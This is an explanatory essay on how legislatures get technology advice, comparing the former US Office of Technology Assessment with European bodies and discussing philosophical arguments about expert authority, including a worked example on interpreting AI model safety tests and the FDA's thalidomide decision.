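Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and take control in January. They would not need a new law to create the office, because the 1972 act is still in force, but they would need one to fund it. Kinzler (2026), in *Revive the Office of Technology Assessment*, was therefore only partly right to argue on 8 December that they could easily revive the office without legislation. The funding law would have to pass the Senate and get President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. A veto over the office alone seems unlikely, since its money would normally be a tiny part of a much larger spending bill. The greater danger is that negotiators will drop the money again.

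By early December there was no sign that either chamber had acted on H.R. 10946. Bills expire when a Congress ends, so unless this one becomes law by early January, Takano and his colleagues will have to introduce it again. They could also ask the new majority to fund the office in its first budget for Congress, without a new version of the bill.

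## How do parliaments in other countries get advice on technology?

Several European parliaments created their own technology assessment bodies in the 1980s, after watching Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Their members had much the same complaint as Senator Bartlett. In France, debates on the nuclear, space and cable programmes convinced parliament that it could not judge the government's decisions, according to the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, a set of profiles from the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment (EPTA) network.

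Technology assessment done by or for a legislature is called parliamentary technology assessment. Nentwich's *Parliamentary Technology Assessment Institutions and Practices* compares 15 of the bodies that do it on features such as the role of members, the source of funding and the choice of subjects. The bodies differ most in who does the work and who controls it.

In the UK, parliament's own staff at the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) write short, neutral briefings. In France, members of parliament investigate subjects themselves through an office called OPECST. The German parliament, the Bundestag, pays an outside research institute to run its Office of Technology Assessment (TAB). In the Netherlands, the Rathenau Institute, an independent public body, advises both parliament and the public.

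| | POST (UK) | OPECST (France) | TAB (Germany) | Rathenau (Netherlands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 1989 | 1983 | 1990 | 1986 |
| Who does the work | Parliamentary staff and visiting PhD students | Members of both chambers, helped by staff | A research institute on a five-year contract | The institute's own researchers |
| Who chooses subjects | Staff, advised by a board of members and scientists | The chambers' leaders and committees send requests | The research committee, by consensus | The institute, which also takes requests from parliament |
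| Staff | 13 permanent (2026) | 13, plus 36 members (2020) | Enough for about 12 projects per round | About 60 (2020) |
| Annual budget | About £756,000 (2020–21) | €300,000 without salaries (2020) | Set by the contract | €5.3 million (2019) |
| Usual output | Briefings of up to 3,600 words, in three to six months | Short notes and full reports; two recent ones took about 7 and 16 months | Long reports and, more recently, short papers | Reports and shorter publications |
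| Recommends a policy? | No | Yes | No, but sets out options | Sometimes |

The budgets and most of the staff numbers come from *Zur Finanzierung von Büros für Technikfolgenabschätzung in ausgewählten europäischen Ländern* (2020), a survey by the Bundestag's research service, so they are several years old.

### Short briefings from inside parliament

Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) began as a charity outside Parliament, and learned societies and scientific foundations paid for its first three years. Both houses took over the funding in 1992 and made the office permanent in 2000, according to the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network (EPTA). Members could therefore see its work before Parliament had to pay for it.

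Members, their staff and parliamentary teams can all suggest subjects. POST's staff rank the suggestions by usefulness to members, timing, what POST's methods would add and whether the parliamentary libraries already cover the subject. They take a shortlist to a board that includes members of both houses, roughly in proportion to party strength, and experts nominated by the national academies.

In *The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology*, Bennett (2026) says his office takes 13 weeks to produce a briefing, called a POSTnote. A PhD student, paid by an outside research funder and supervised by a permanent member of staff, does much of the research and writing. The student starts by reading the literature, interviews at most 15 people and finishes a draft by week eight. Two parliamentary colleagues check the draft for impartiality. Outside reviewers, including the government department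 concerned and people with different views on the subject, then have ten working days to comment.

POST can produce about 30 major briefings a year, while OTA published 20 to 30 reports a year with more than ten times as many permanent staff. This comparison makes POST look more efficient than it is, because a POSTnote has a limit of 3,600 words and OTA's assessments were often whole books. About 30 students a year also work on POST's briefings but aren't counted as permanent staff. In 13 weeks, a student can summarise existing research on missile defence, but could hardly have worked out how a Soviet planner might defeat it.

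POSTnotes contain no conclusions or recommendations from POST itself. Some end with a table of points that a member might consider when developing a policy, but these are less developed than the options OTA tried to provide. Since OTA's options were often its weakest work, POST may be right to offer less.

Three members cited POST's research in a July 2025 debate on generative AI in schools. Bennett counts 54 debates, committee reports and library briefings that cited the office between January and July that year. A citation shows that somebody found a briefing useful, but not that it changed anyone's mind. Committees also use the briefings to decide what to investigate, which is close to the influence Bruce Bimber thought OTA had.

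### Members who write their own reports

OPECST consists of 18 deputies from the National Assembly and 18 senators. The chair alternates between the two chambers every three years, and a council of 24 scientists advises the members. For each study the office appoints rapporteurs, members who lead the investigation and present the results to their colleagues.

For example, in September 2025 Aurélie Trouvé, who chaired the Assembly's economic affairs committee, asked for a study of the insecticide acetamiprid. A deputy and a senator presented their draft note about seven months later, on 30 April 2026, according to OPECST's minutes (2026). This was much faster than a full OTA assessment, though a note is also much smaller.

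A member who has investigated a subject can also argue for the findings in the chamber, which OTA's analysts could not do. Christian Bataille, a deputy, studied radioactive waste for OPECST in 1990. In December 1991 parliament passed a law on research into managing the waste, and people still call it the Bataille law. The link between report and law is easier to see here than in most of OTA's work, but the influence of the evidence is difficult to separate from that of the politician who presented it.

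The obvious drawback is a loss of neutrality. OPECST's *ChatGPT, et après ?* (2024), the summary of a report on AI, opens with a parody of the *Communist Manifesto* in which the spectre haunting the world is artificial intelligence. It then says that AI feeds "irrational anxieties" as well as excessive expectations. POST, by contrast, tells its writers to avoid emotive language. A legislator seriously worried about AI might doubt that the French rapporteurs approached the subject with an open mind.

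The Finnish parliament's Committee for the Future is made up of members of parliament and has a small research budget and one permanent scientific expert. Its goal, according to its profile on EPTA's website, is "not research but rather policy".

### A research institute under contract

The Bundestag invites bids to run TAB every five years. A technology assessment institute at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology has won every time since 1990, often with different partners. The university's leaders cannot instruct TAB's head about its advice. Grunwald (2026), in *Science Advice to Parliaments*, explains that this rule is meant to stop the university from using the office to lobby for itself. The precaution is reasonable because a large research institution has an interest in how parliament spends money on science.

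About every 18 months, TAB asks all the Bundestag's committees and party groups what they want it to study. It receives 40 to 50 requests and can handle about 12. The staff propose a selection, which the research committee must approve by consensus. Bundestag committees normally decide by majority, and the governing parties always have a majority on them, so under the normal rule they could reject every subject that might embarrass ministers.

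Grunwald, who heads the office, says that consensus prevents the majority from suppressing the minority's requests. But consensus gives every party a veto, so the majority can still block a subject it dislikes. The opposition can block the majority's subjects in return, which gives both sides a reason to bargain.

The committee decides the subjects, but politicians have no say in the findings. TAB commissions papers from outside specialists, combines them in a report and usually sets out several possible policies without choosing one. The committee's formal approval of the report confirms only that TAB has fulfilled its contract, and the parties then argue about what to do.

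After TAB's study of nanotechnology, the Bundestag called on the government in 2003 to support research into whether tiny engineered particles are dangerous to health, a subject that few members would have known much about. A later study found that a long, widespread power cut would probably cause many deaths within days, and led to a review of civil protection.

Another of Grunwald's examples, TAB's study of summer time, is less convincing. German Christian Democrats passed the study to their allies in the European Parliament, which voted in 2019 to end the twice-yearly clock changes. The change could take effect only if member states agreed on a common timetable, and Europeans were still changing their clocks years later, although Grunwald writes that the study led to the abolition of summer time.

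### An independent public institute

The Rathenau Institute is by far the largest of the four. It belongs to the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences, and about 86% of its income in 2019 was public money. Its official task is to contribute to public debate as well as political judgement, according to *Brief van de minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap, 2024), a letter with which the education minister sent parliament the institute's programme for the next two years.

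van Est, Nentwich and colleagues argue that the label "parliamentary" is too narrow for bodies like these, which also have ties to government, science and the public. The Rathenau Institute is a good example. It can start a study that no committee has asked for, whereas OTA never examined the superconducting super collider, perhaps because no committee chair wanted it to. The disadvantage is that the institute may spend a year on something no legislator wants to read.

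Dutch legislators ask the Rathenau Instituut for help. On 30 September 2025 the lower house accepted a proposal from its digital affairs committee to ask the institute for a study of algorithms and interference (Tweede Kamer, *Stemming brief Verzoek aan het Rathenau Instituut inzake een onderzoek naar algoritmen*, 2025). This is good evidence that legislators want the institute's advice, but it does not show that the institute's reports have changed a law.

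Switzerland has a smaller body of this kind, the foundation TA-SWISS, which received about CHF 1.9 million from the federal government in 2019.

### The European Parliament and the EPTA network

The European Parliament launched its Science and Technology Options Assessment (STOA) in 1987. According to EPTA, members and committees propose subjects, and outside scientific institutions carry out most of the studies. STOA therefore resembles the German office most closely, but it uses a range of institutions, while a single institution runs the German office. STOA's own staff now also do foresight work, which explores how a technology might develop.

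EPTA connects these advisers but does not advise any parliament itself. It dates from 1990 and now has 23 members, some of them outside Europe. The GAO is an associate member. Members can run joint projects, but EPTA's *Organisational rules* make the participating members solely responsible for the results. A wider network, globalTA, brings together more than 30 non-profit institutions from around the world, according to *Technology assessment in a globalized world* (2023), ITAS's notice of an open-access book by some of the network's members.

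### How quickly have they studied AI?

OPECST's main report on AI came out of its fortieth anniversary celebration in July 2023. The leaders of both chambers asked for the study at the same time, a procedure that the office's president, Stéphane Piednoir, called rare (OPECST, 2024). The three rapporteurs presented the report on 28 November 2024, about 16 months after the anniversary and two years after the release of ChatGPT.

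The office has since worked faster by doing less on each topic. Its scientific council discussed how scientists use AI on 15 May 2025, and the members considered the conclusions on 12 June, according to OPECST (2025). On 2 April 2026 the office held a public hearing on where AI was going, recorded in OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 222* (2026), and two rapporteurs presented their conclusions four weeks later. A hearing can keep members up to date, but they have to rely heavily on what the witnesses choose to tell them, which is the problem Congress created OTA to solve.

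Germany's TAB recently published a short paper on AI-assisted interpreting. In November 2026, EPTA listed two other TAB studies on AI among its members' new projects, one on the potential and risks of AI agents and the other on how AI might change lawmaking. The GAO had published its two-page document on agents the year before. TAB's full study of agents should be much more thorough, but its selection process makes it slow to start. A subject that becomes urgent just after one selection round closes could wait almost 18 months for the next, unless the committee makes an exception.

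The Rathenau Institute put digitalisation first among the five themes in its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026). POST has no AI department, but one of the eight academics it places in parliament for three days a week specialises in AI. These academics keep their university posts and help with members' questions, briefings on bills and staff training. This may be the quickest arrangement of all, because parliament can ask somebody who already knows the subject without first commissioning a study.

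POST also uses AI in its own work. In 2024 it asked hundreds of experts which issues parliament might face over the next five years, and used an AI tool to help process their answers. Bennett says this allowed a larger consultation than the office could otherwise have run. POST has tried using AI to summarize interviews and long briefings. These tools save time on reading and sorting, but do little to shorten the ten working days that outside reviewers need.

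Most of these projects are about particular uses of AI, such as teaching, translation or scientific research, which advisers can study from published research and interviews. To judge whether a company's newest model is dangerous, they would need access to the model or to the company's own tests, and getting that access is harder than writing quickly.

### Why Denmark and Flanders closed theirs

The Danish Board of Technology was one of the best-known bodies of this kind and, according to *Cross-European Technology Assessment*, a founding member of EPTA. It was famous for its consensus conferences, in which members of the public question experts and write a joint statement.

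On 15 November 2011 all the parties in the Danish parliament agreed to add DKK 300 million to a research reserve. They paid for part of it by ending the board's grant, which was DKK 10.5 million that year, or 3.5% of the increase. The Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012), the bill that carried out the decision, came with detailed notes that described the board's work and the savings but did not criticize the quality of the work.

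Three days after the deal, the heads of the other European bodies wrote to the Danish parliament that they were "very surprised" and described the board as a leader in the field (EPTA, 2011). But the board's reputation among foreign specialists did not help it much at home. Delvenne, Charlier and colleagues, in *De- and Re-Institutionalizing Technology Assessment in Contemporary Knowledge-Based Economies*, cite research by Horst, who found that many Danes seemed unaware that the board existed.

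The board's independence probably made it easier to drop, because legislators had little control over its work and few personal ties to it. By law, no member of parliament could sit on its governing body, which chose what the board studied. Parliament and the government could suggest topics but not insist on them. The minister chose the chair and three other members of the governing body, while unions, employers, local governments and other organisations nominated the remaining seven.

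The board continued as a non-profit foundation, which took over its name in June 2012 and began to earn its own income. According to EPTA, the foundation planned to keep its projects independent of the people paying for them. Its reliance on customers still makes it hard to study subjects that no one will pay for.

The parliament of Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, founded its institute in 2000. Ten years later its leaders set up a cross-party group to review the institute and two other bodies. The green party's representative walked out in May 2011, saying that the group was prejudiced and had moved too quickly towards closure. That October the leaders decided to close the institute by the end of 2012. According to EPTA, they justified the decision by saying that a parliament should not pay for research that others could do better.

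They also suggested replacing the institute's advice with a committee of members and scientists, as in Catalonia, but soon abandoned the idea. In July 2012 the Flemish government moved the research, and much of the money, to a public technology institute called VITO. Flanders still paid for technology assessment, but its parliament no longer had its own adviser.

Party politics may have contributed. Delvenne and colleagues note that green and socialist politicians had led the creation of the Flemish institute and that its supporters tended to play down this connection, but they do not claim that it caused the closure. Party politics is an even weaker explanation in Denmark, because every party accepted the deal.

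### What do the survivors have that OTA lacked?

Grunwald gives four reasons for TAB's success: an outside institute runs it, scientists and politicians have separate tasks, each contract lasts only five years, and the parties choose subjects by consensus. He says consensus spared TAB the party-political failures of OTA, but this exaggerates the difference between the two offices. OTA's board was also split evenly between the parties, and many of the people who voted to close the office praised its staff.

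A more important difference may be who could ask for a study. Under OTA's rules, requests came mainly from committee chairs, who in the House were always Democrats until 1995. In Germany, every party group can propose subjects, including those in opposition. In the UK, any member can suggest one to POST. In France, OPECST's members do the investigating themselves. When power changes hands in these countries, the new majority is therefore more likely to include people who have already used the office.

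TAB has survived several changes of majority. OTA faced a new majority in the House only once, and closed within a year.

In French-speaking Belgium, a council was responsible for assessing technology for the regional parliament and government from 1994. It completed four studies but never received a formal request from either, and it gave up in 2002. Its experience supports Erica Goldman's view that such bodies fail for lack of demand, which can happen even if nobody dislikes their findings.

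Low cost does not seem to protect these offices much from closure. The Danish board lost its grant even though it was smaller than the Rathenau Institute, which itself spent less than a fifth of OTA's last full budget after adjusting for inflation. A secure place in a larger organisation may help more. POST shares a department with the House of Commons Library, which answers thousands of members' questions each year, and the French chambers supply OPECST's staff. Closing POST or OPECST would save little and would upset colleagues whom members rely on for other things.

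Germany's five-year contract offers another kind of protection. OTA and the Danish board both depended on annual budgets, so legislators could cut them to free up money for something else. The Bundestag instead decides every five years whether it still wants the service, and in 2023 it renewed the mandate unanimously.

There are too few cases to know which of these features matters most, and none of them is a guarantee. After each German election, 60% to 80% of the research committee's members are new, and most have never heard of TAB, so its staff have to introduce themselves and win the committee's trust again.

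## Can experts advise without ruling?

OTA could not make decisions that bound Congress, and the parliamentary offices in Germany, Britain and the Netherlands cannot bind their parliaments either. This arrangement suits politicians, since an adviser who could make binding decisions would take over part of their job. Political philosophers have looked for a better justification.

The usual argument is that a public decision requires judging both what will happen and what is worth having, including what to give up for it. Experts know more than other people about what will happen, but their training gives them no special claim to decide what it is worth. Even a person who knew the best decision would not, for that reason alone, have a right to impose it. Citizens and the politicians they elect should therefore choose the goals, while experts supply the facts and work out how to reach them.

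Some critics reply that ignorant people have no right to rule either. Others doubt that anyone can separate facts from values well enough to divide the work this way.

### Dahl's hardest case

Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, used the term "guardianship" for rule by a small group chosen for its knowledge and virtue, an idea that goes back to Plato. Dahl tested the idea on nuclear weapons in a lecture in Chile, *Las armas nucleares* (1985). He thought the case for guardians was probably stronger there than anywhere else. Few subjects are as complicated, and none has such large consequences.

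Dahl asked his audience to compare two strategies. One offers a good chance of avoiding nuclear war indefinitely, but if war came, it would kill almost everyone in the United States. The other is less likely to prevent war, but a war would kill only about a quarter of the population. Suppose the chance of war is 5% under the first strategy and 20% under the second (these figures are invented). Both strategies then have the same expected death toll, one-twentieth of the population. Physicists and generals can improve the estimates, but they cannot use their expertise to settle which strategy is better, because that depends on how much worse it is to lose a whole country than a quarter of one.

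Dahl also doubted that specialists were as reliable about means as they believed. American planners had put several warheads on each missile. Critics relying largely on common sense predicted that the Soviet Union would do the same and that arms control would become harder, and both happened. This argument is weaker than the first, because a few mistakes by experts do not show that other people would have made fewer.

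He objected to guardians partly because people who gave them power could recover it only by revolution, whereas a democracy can take back power it delegates. This argument therefore counts heavily against epistocracy, but much less against an agency whose powers the legislature can change.

### "What makes you boss?"

In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of an online debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, the philosopher David Estlund asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He accepts that some people know better than others what the government should do, but argues that this knowledge doesn't give them the right to do it.

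Patients do what doctors tell them, but a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, as Estlund (2009) points out in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*. Most people have never consented to their government, so a government of experts would need some other justification.

Estlund thinks a claim to expertise can justify power only if a wide range of reasonable people could accept it. If Catholics were right about God, and knowing best were enough to justify making the laws, they would be entitled to rule everyone else, including people who sincerely believed they were wrong. Estlund does not count objections based on crazy or vicious views, such as a racist's objection to equal rights. Even so, he doubts that a wide enough range of reasonable people could accept any division of citizens into those who know and those who do not.

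Caplan objected in Cato Unbound (2006) that a majority also gives orders to people who disagree with it, and that "because I know best" was a much better reason for doing so than "because there are more of us". In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund agreed that some people can legitimately give orders to others, and denied only that knowing best is enough to make those orders legitimate.

Estlund's own defence of democracy is that its decisions have authority partly because public discussion and voting tend to produce better results than chance, and reasonable people can see that they do. He does not base this authority on numbers or fairness. Flipping a coin between two policies would be perfectly fair, but hardly anyone would feel bound by the result. He compares democracy to a jury trial. Juries sometimes make mistakes, but a jailer should still not free a convicted prisoner he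 believes is innocent, because the trial was a reliable procedure that people had good reason to accept.

The philosopher Thomas Mulligan objects that the same test would rule out democracy and every other plausible system. Some reasonable people object to majority rule too. This is a serious problem for Estlund because his conclusion depends heavily on whose objections count as reasonable, and he deliberately leaves that vague.

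Viehoff's *Authority and Expertise* offers a more practical argument that avoids the problem. Obeying an expert helps people only if they can tell who the expert is and what the expert wants them to do. In a divided society, citizens often cannot tell, or would choose different experts, so no expert has authority over all of them. This seems right for politics as a whole but is less convincing for a narrow subject such as cracked balconies, where nearly everyone would choose a structural engineer.

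Estlund has since taken the opposing case more seriously. Parents may overrule a small child to prevent serious mistakes. In *Epistocratic Paternalism*, Estlund (2019) asks whether a large enough gap in competence could also justify giving some adults more political power than others. He does not conclude that it could, but he argues that defenders of democracy need an answer.

### Brennan's case for a competent electorate

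Jason Brennan makes the most direct case for epistocracy without claiming that experts should be in charge. *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (Brennan 2011) begins with a criminal trial. One jury ignores the evidence and convicts, another convicts because of a bizarre conspiracy theory, and a third convicts because the defendant is a Muslim. The state would wrong the defendant by enforcing any of these verdicts, even if the defendant happened to be guilty and the same jurors had decided their other cases well.

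Brennan derives a competence principle from this, under which nobody may take away people's life, liberty or property, or seriously damage their prospects, through a decision made incompetently or by incompetent people. Governments make decisions with these stakes all the time and impose them by force. Voters choose the people who make them, so Brennan thinks the principle applies to voters as well. Democracies already apply it to children, who cannot vote.

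Brennan's argument largely avoids Estlund's question. He claims only that incompetence can disqualify people from ruling others, so he does not have to show that knowledge gives anybody a right to rule. A vote is a small share of power over other citizens, and he thinks those citizens are entitled to ask what justifies it.

Brennan considers a voter exam, similar to a driving test, on basic social science and the candidates. He concedes that reasonable people would disagree about what to put in it, so it would probably fail Estlund's test of general acceptability. But if universal suffrage violates the competence principle, both systems are flawed and a society has to choose between them. Brennan believes the exam would be the lesser injustice and would probably lead to better government.

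History gives some reason to doubt the second claim. Southern American states used literacy tests and poll taxes to keep Black citizens from voting, and many poor whites lost the vote too. Christiano (2019), in *Democracy, Participation, and Information*, cites the economic historian Gavin Wright, who found that Black Southerners lost much of their school funding after they lost the vote and regained a significant part of it soon after the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Brennan could fairly reply that those tests were never honest attempts to measure competence. But somebody has to write and mark any exam, and people in power have an interest in who passes. No modern democracy has tried an honest voter exam, so nobody knows whether one would stay honest.

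The jury analogy also suggests a less drastic remedy. When jurors do not understand DNA evidence, the court hears an expert witness, but the jurors still deliver the verdict. An office like OTA advises legislators in a similar way, making their decisions more competent without taking away anyone's vote.

Expert advice is an incomplete remedy because legislators can ignore it. A court can overturn a verdict if it learns that the jury decided corruptly or incompetently, but it would not normally strike down a law because members of Congress had ignored a report. Brennan's argument is therefore a more serious problem for the advisory model than it first appears, because if people have a right to competent decisions, good advice that nobody reads does not satisfy it.

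### Ends for citizens, means for experts

Thomas Christiano (2012), in a chapter of *Deliberative Systems*, argues that citizens can rely on people who know more than they do and still be "in the driver's seat" if they choose society's basic aims and decide how to trade them off. They do this by electing representatives who stand for different packages of aims. Legislators then bargain over the packages, and officials and experts work out how to achieve the agreed aims.

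*Values Only Voting* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2017) explains the proposal with an election between a free-trade candidate and a protectionist. Voters may not know enough economics to choose between them, but they can decide how much they care about cheap goods compared with secure jobs. Economists can then estimate how a tariff would affect prices and job security.

Christiano gives two reasons for dividing the work here. People learn about their own values and interests in everyday life, but learning economics or engineering is a full-time job. They also have more at stake in the choice of aims than in disputes between scientific theories, which are less likely to favour one part of society.

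Experts also restrict what politicians can reasonably do. Christiano wants experts to filter out theories that have no substantial support among specialists and leave politicians free to use the rest. If economists disagree about how many jobs a tariff would save, a legislator may rely on any of the serious estimates, but not on one that no competent economist would defend.

But he does not think citizens can leave research entirely to the experts. People affected by a policy may notice things that contradict an accepted theory, and researchers may neglect the problems of groups none of them belong to. In his 2019 article he adds that his model is incomplete, because citizens also need reasonable confidence that the government is pursuing the aims they chose. They need facts to have that confidence, which is a good reason to publish expert advice, as OTA did with most of its reports, instead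 of giving it to legislators in private.

Another difficulty is that people often discover what they want only after learning what they would have to give up for it. Few voters have a settled opinion on how many jobs they would trade for a cleaner river. Analysts who tell them that the choice is between 200 jobs and 30% less pollution have already decided which effects to count and which plans to compare.

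### Values in the evidence

In *Science, Truth, and Democracy*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher argues that scientists look for significant truths, and that what counts as significant depends on the context. Somebody therefore has to decide which questions are worth asking. The findings of OTA's polygraph study, for example, were sound, but the study left out privacy, so an employee who objected to the test mainly on privacy grounds would have found little support in it.

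Richard Sclove made a similar complaint in *Reinventing Technology Assessment* (2010). He thought OTA gave readers a misleading impression of neutrality, because its analysts made value judgments that readers could not easily see. He wanted panels of ordinary citizens to join the experts in assessments, partly on the Danish model.

In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), Sheila Jasanoff studied the scientific committees that advise American regulators. She found that scientists and officials negotiate the boundary between science and policy, often while working on a particular case, rather than finding one already in place. She did not regard this as corruption, and thought that careful negotiation could produce advice that both sides trusted.

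The philosopher Heather Douglas extended the argument to how much proof scientists require. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) discusses a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Over the years, different groups of pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Calling a doubtful slide cancerous may lead to unnecessary regulation, while calling it harmless may leave people exposed to a poison. A pathologist who can't tell from the slide therefore has to consider which mistake would be worse.

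Douglas holds that values may affect how much evidence is enough but are never evidence themselves, so she does not conclude that scientists may believe whatever suits their politics. Her argument also applies to OTA's polygraph study, since no experiment can establish how many people must be wrongly accused before an error rate is significant.

### What does "passed" mean?

A value judgment can be hidden in a technical finding. In a hypothetical case, a company wants to release a new AI model. Before testing it, experts estimate a 1% chance that it has a dangerous ability. The test detects the ability 80% of the time when it is present and gives a false alarm 10% of the time when it is absent. The model passes the test.

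Among 10,000 such models, about 100 are dangerous, and the test misses 20 of them. Of the 9,900 harmless models, 8,910 pass. So 20 of the 8,930 models that pass are dangerous, which is about 0.22%, or 1 in 450. That is less than a quarter of the 1% risk before testing.

Whether 0.22% is low enough depends on what is at stake. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model causes 10,000 units of harm, and that release brings 10 units of benefit whether or not the model is dangerous. Release is then worthwhile only if

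probability of danger × 10,000 < 10,

so the probability must be below 0.1%. This is the risk threshold, the probability of harm above which a decision-maker would forbid the release. At 0.22%, the answer is no. If the benefit is 50 units, the threshold rises to 0.5% and the answer is yes.

The model and its test result are the same in both cases. The decisions differ because of the value placed on the benefit, which the test does not measure. If the testers report only that the model "passed", a minister may assume it is safe to release. The testers may have meant only that they found nothing, or they may have chosen a threshold themselves without saying so.

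The testers also choose the pass mark. They could make the test stricter, so that it catches 95% of dangerous models but raises false alarms for 30% of harmless ones. A model that passes then has a 0.07% chance of being dangerous, which is low enough for release even if the benefit is 10 units. But the stricter test wrongly flags 2,970 of the 9,900 harmless models instead of 990. The testers face Douglas's problem again, because they must decide how many harmless models they would hold back to catch one more dangerous one.

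Testers could report the probability and let politicians choose the threshold. This would be a large improvement, but the probability depends on the original estimate of 1%, which is itself a judgment when a model is new. One honest expert could easily estimate 3% and another 0.4%. If the estimate were 3%, the risk after a clean result would be 0.68%, too high for release even with a benefit of 50 units. If it were 0.4%, the risk would be 0.09%, low enough for release with a benefit of 10.

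### The honest broker

Roger Pielke, a political scientist, accepts that values influence advice and asks what role an adviser should play. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), he distinguishes an issue advocate, who argues for one option, from an honest broker, who sets out a range of options so that decision-makers can choose according to their own values. He does not object to open advocacy, but mainly criticizes advisers who claim to be reporting the science while steering their audience towards one policy.

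Pielke thinks experts don't always need to list options. When a tornado is approaching, everybody wants to survive, and an expert only needs to say where it is heading. A range of options is useful when people want different things or the facts are uncertain, and both are true of the release of the AI model.

An honest broker might add the option of releasing the model only if it passes a second test. The table shows the expected benefit minus the expected harm of each option after the first clean result. These values hold if the second test is as accurate as the first, makes its mistakes independently and costs nothing.

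| Option | If release is worth 10 units | If release is worth 50 units |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | −12.4 | 27.6 |
| Test again, and release only if the result is clean | 4.5 | 40.4 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

The table lets a legislator see that the case for immediate release depends on a value judgment about how much the benefit is worth, and ask who would receive the benefit. It also shows that a choice between releasing and refusing left out the option that does best in both columns. OTA's practice of offering options had the same advantage when its analysts compared them.

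The table does not show that the original estimate might have been 0.4% or 3%, who decided that a disaster would be 1,000 times as bad as losing a small benefit, or whether harm to bystanders counts the same as lost profit. A second test might also miss exactly what the first one missed, which would make it worthless. The calculation also leaves out the preference of some people to refuse a small chance of disaster even when the average result is good.

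The wording of the options can also affect which one legislators choose. Dahl described an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people chose the first. When the researchers described the same programmes by the number who would die, most people chose the second. This reversal was as common among sophisticated respondents as among naive ones. An adviser who wanted to avoid steering legislators could give both descriptions, but would first have to know that wording has this effect.

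### Letting other people challenge the experts

Pielke's solution relies heavily on the adviser's honesty and self-knowledge. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk focuses instead on institutions that would let outsiders question expert advice. In *Politics and Expertise* (2021), she proposes a revised version of the "science court", an idea from the 1960s. In her version, experts would argue opposing cases before a jury of ordinary citizens.

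In the AI example, one expert could argue that the original risk was 3% and another that it was 0.4%. The jurors could notice that the decision depended on this disagreement without understanding every detail of the test. OTA's advisory panels also brought opponents together, but their members were mostly experts and people with a stake in the subject.

Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak also believe that democracies need expertise but that non-experts must oversee it, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business's *Why the Experts Should Answer to the Amateurs*. An amateur who cannot repeat a calculation can still ask why the adviser considered only two options or who would suffer if the estimate were wrong.

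A public contest could also make the experts less reliable. Dahl quotes John Kemeny, the mathematician who led the presidential commission on the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Kemeny said he had met distinguished scientists whose beliefs bordered on religion, and who claimed certainty when they knew they could speak only of small probabilities. A science court would give such people an audience and a reason to exaggerate. It would also need time to choose jurors and hear both sides while the company waited to release its model.

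A legislature could get some of the same benefit more cheaply by requiring its advisers to publish the competing estimates next to the table of options and name who supplied each one. A member who thought 1% was too low could then see whether 3% would change the decision, and ask the expert who preferred that figure to defend it.

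## What does binding expert authority achieve, and what does it cost?

Publishing competing estimates makes advice easier to question, but a legislature can still ignore it. In some fields Congress has therefore let experts decide. By law, a new drug needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can be sold, and a new nuclear reactor needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Between 1988 and 2005, five temporary commissions drew up lists of military bases to close. Congress could reject a list only as a whole, so the commissions had more power than advisers but less than the FDA or NRC.

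The influence of these bodies is much easier to trace than OTA's, because refused licences and closed bases are public record. It is harder to say whether their decisions left people better off.

### Thalidomide and the medicines that came late

In September 1960 the American company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. Under a 1938 law, the drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier, thought the evidence of safety was inadequate and returned the application as incomplete. She returned it each time the company resubmitted it, although its staff contacted her and her superiors about 50 times.

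In November 1961 thalidomide's German manufacturer withdrew the drug because it caused severe birth defects. About 10,000 babies worldwide were born with missing or malformed limbs and other injuries. The FDA counted 17 in the United States, where more than a thousand doctors had received samples for loosely supervised trials.

Kelsey did not know that thalidomide harmed fetuses, and her main worry was nerve damage in adults. But the law required the company to show that the drug was safe, so her doubts were enough to stop its sale. An adviser with the same doubts could have written a memo, but the company could still have been selling thalidomide before the end of 1960.

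In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and a drug could no longer go on sale just because the FDA had not objected. Unlike OTA, the FDA can make a company produce better evidence by keeping its drug off the market until the company runs a better trial.

The stricter law delayed some good drugs. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that companies had introduced about 41 new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962 but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. The decline had begun before 1962, and some of the missing drugs were probably useless. But British doctors could prescribe the heart drug propranolol from 1965, while the FDA did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1976.

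An example with invented numbers shows why officials might wait too long. Suppose a heart drug would save 2,000 lives a year if it works as expected, but there is a 5% chance that it is dangerous and would kill 10,000 people before doctors noticed. Another year of trials would reveal the danger. Waiting would prevent an expected 500 deaths from the drug (5% of 10,000) but allow an expected 1,900 deaths that the drug would have prevented (95% of 2,000), so the agency should approve it now. If the chance of danger were 25%, waiting would prevent an expected 2,500 deaths and allow 1,500, so the agency should wait.

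An official who fears blame may delay good drugs as well as bad ones. People harmed by a bad drug can be identified and can sue, but nobody can identify the patients who would have survived with a drug they never received. Alexander Schmidt, then head of the FDA, said in 1974 that he could not find a single case of a congressional committee investigating the agency for failing to approve a drug, while hearings criticising it for approving one were too frequent to count.

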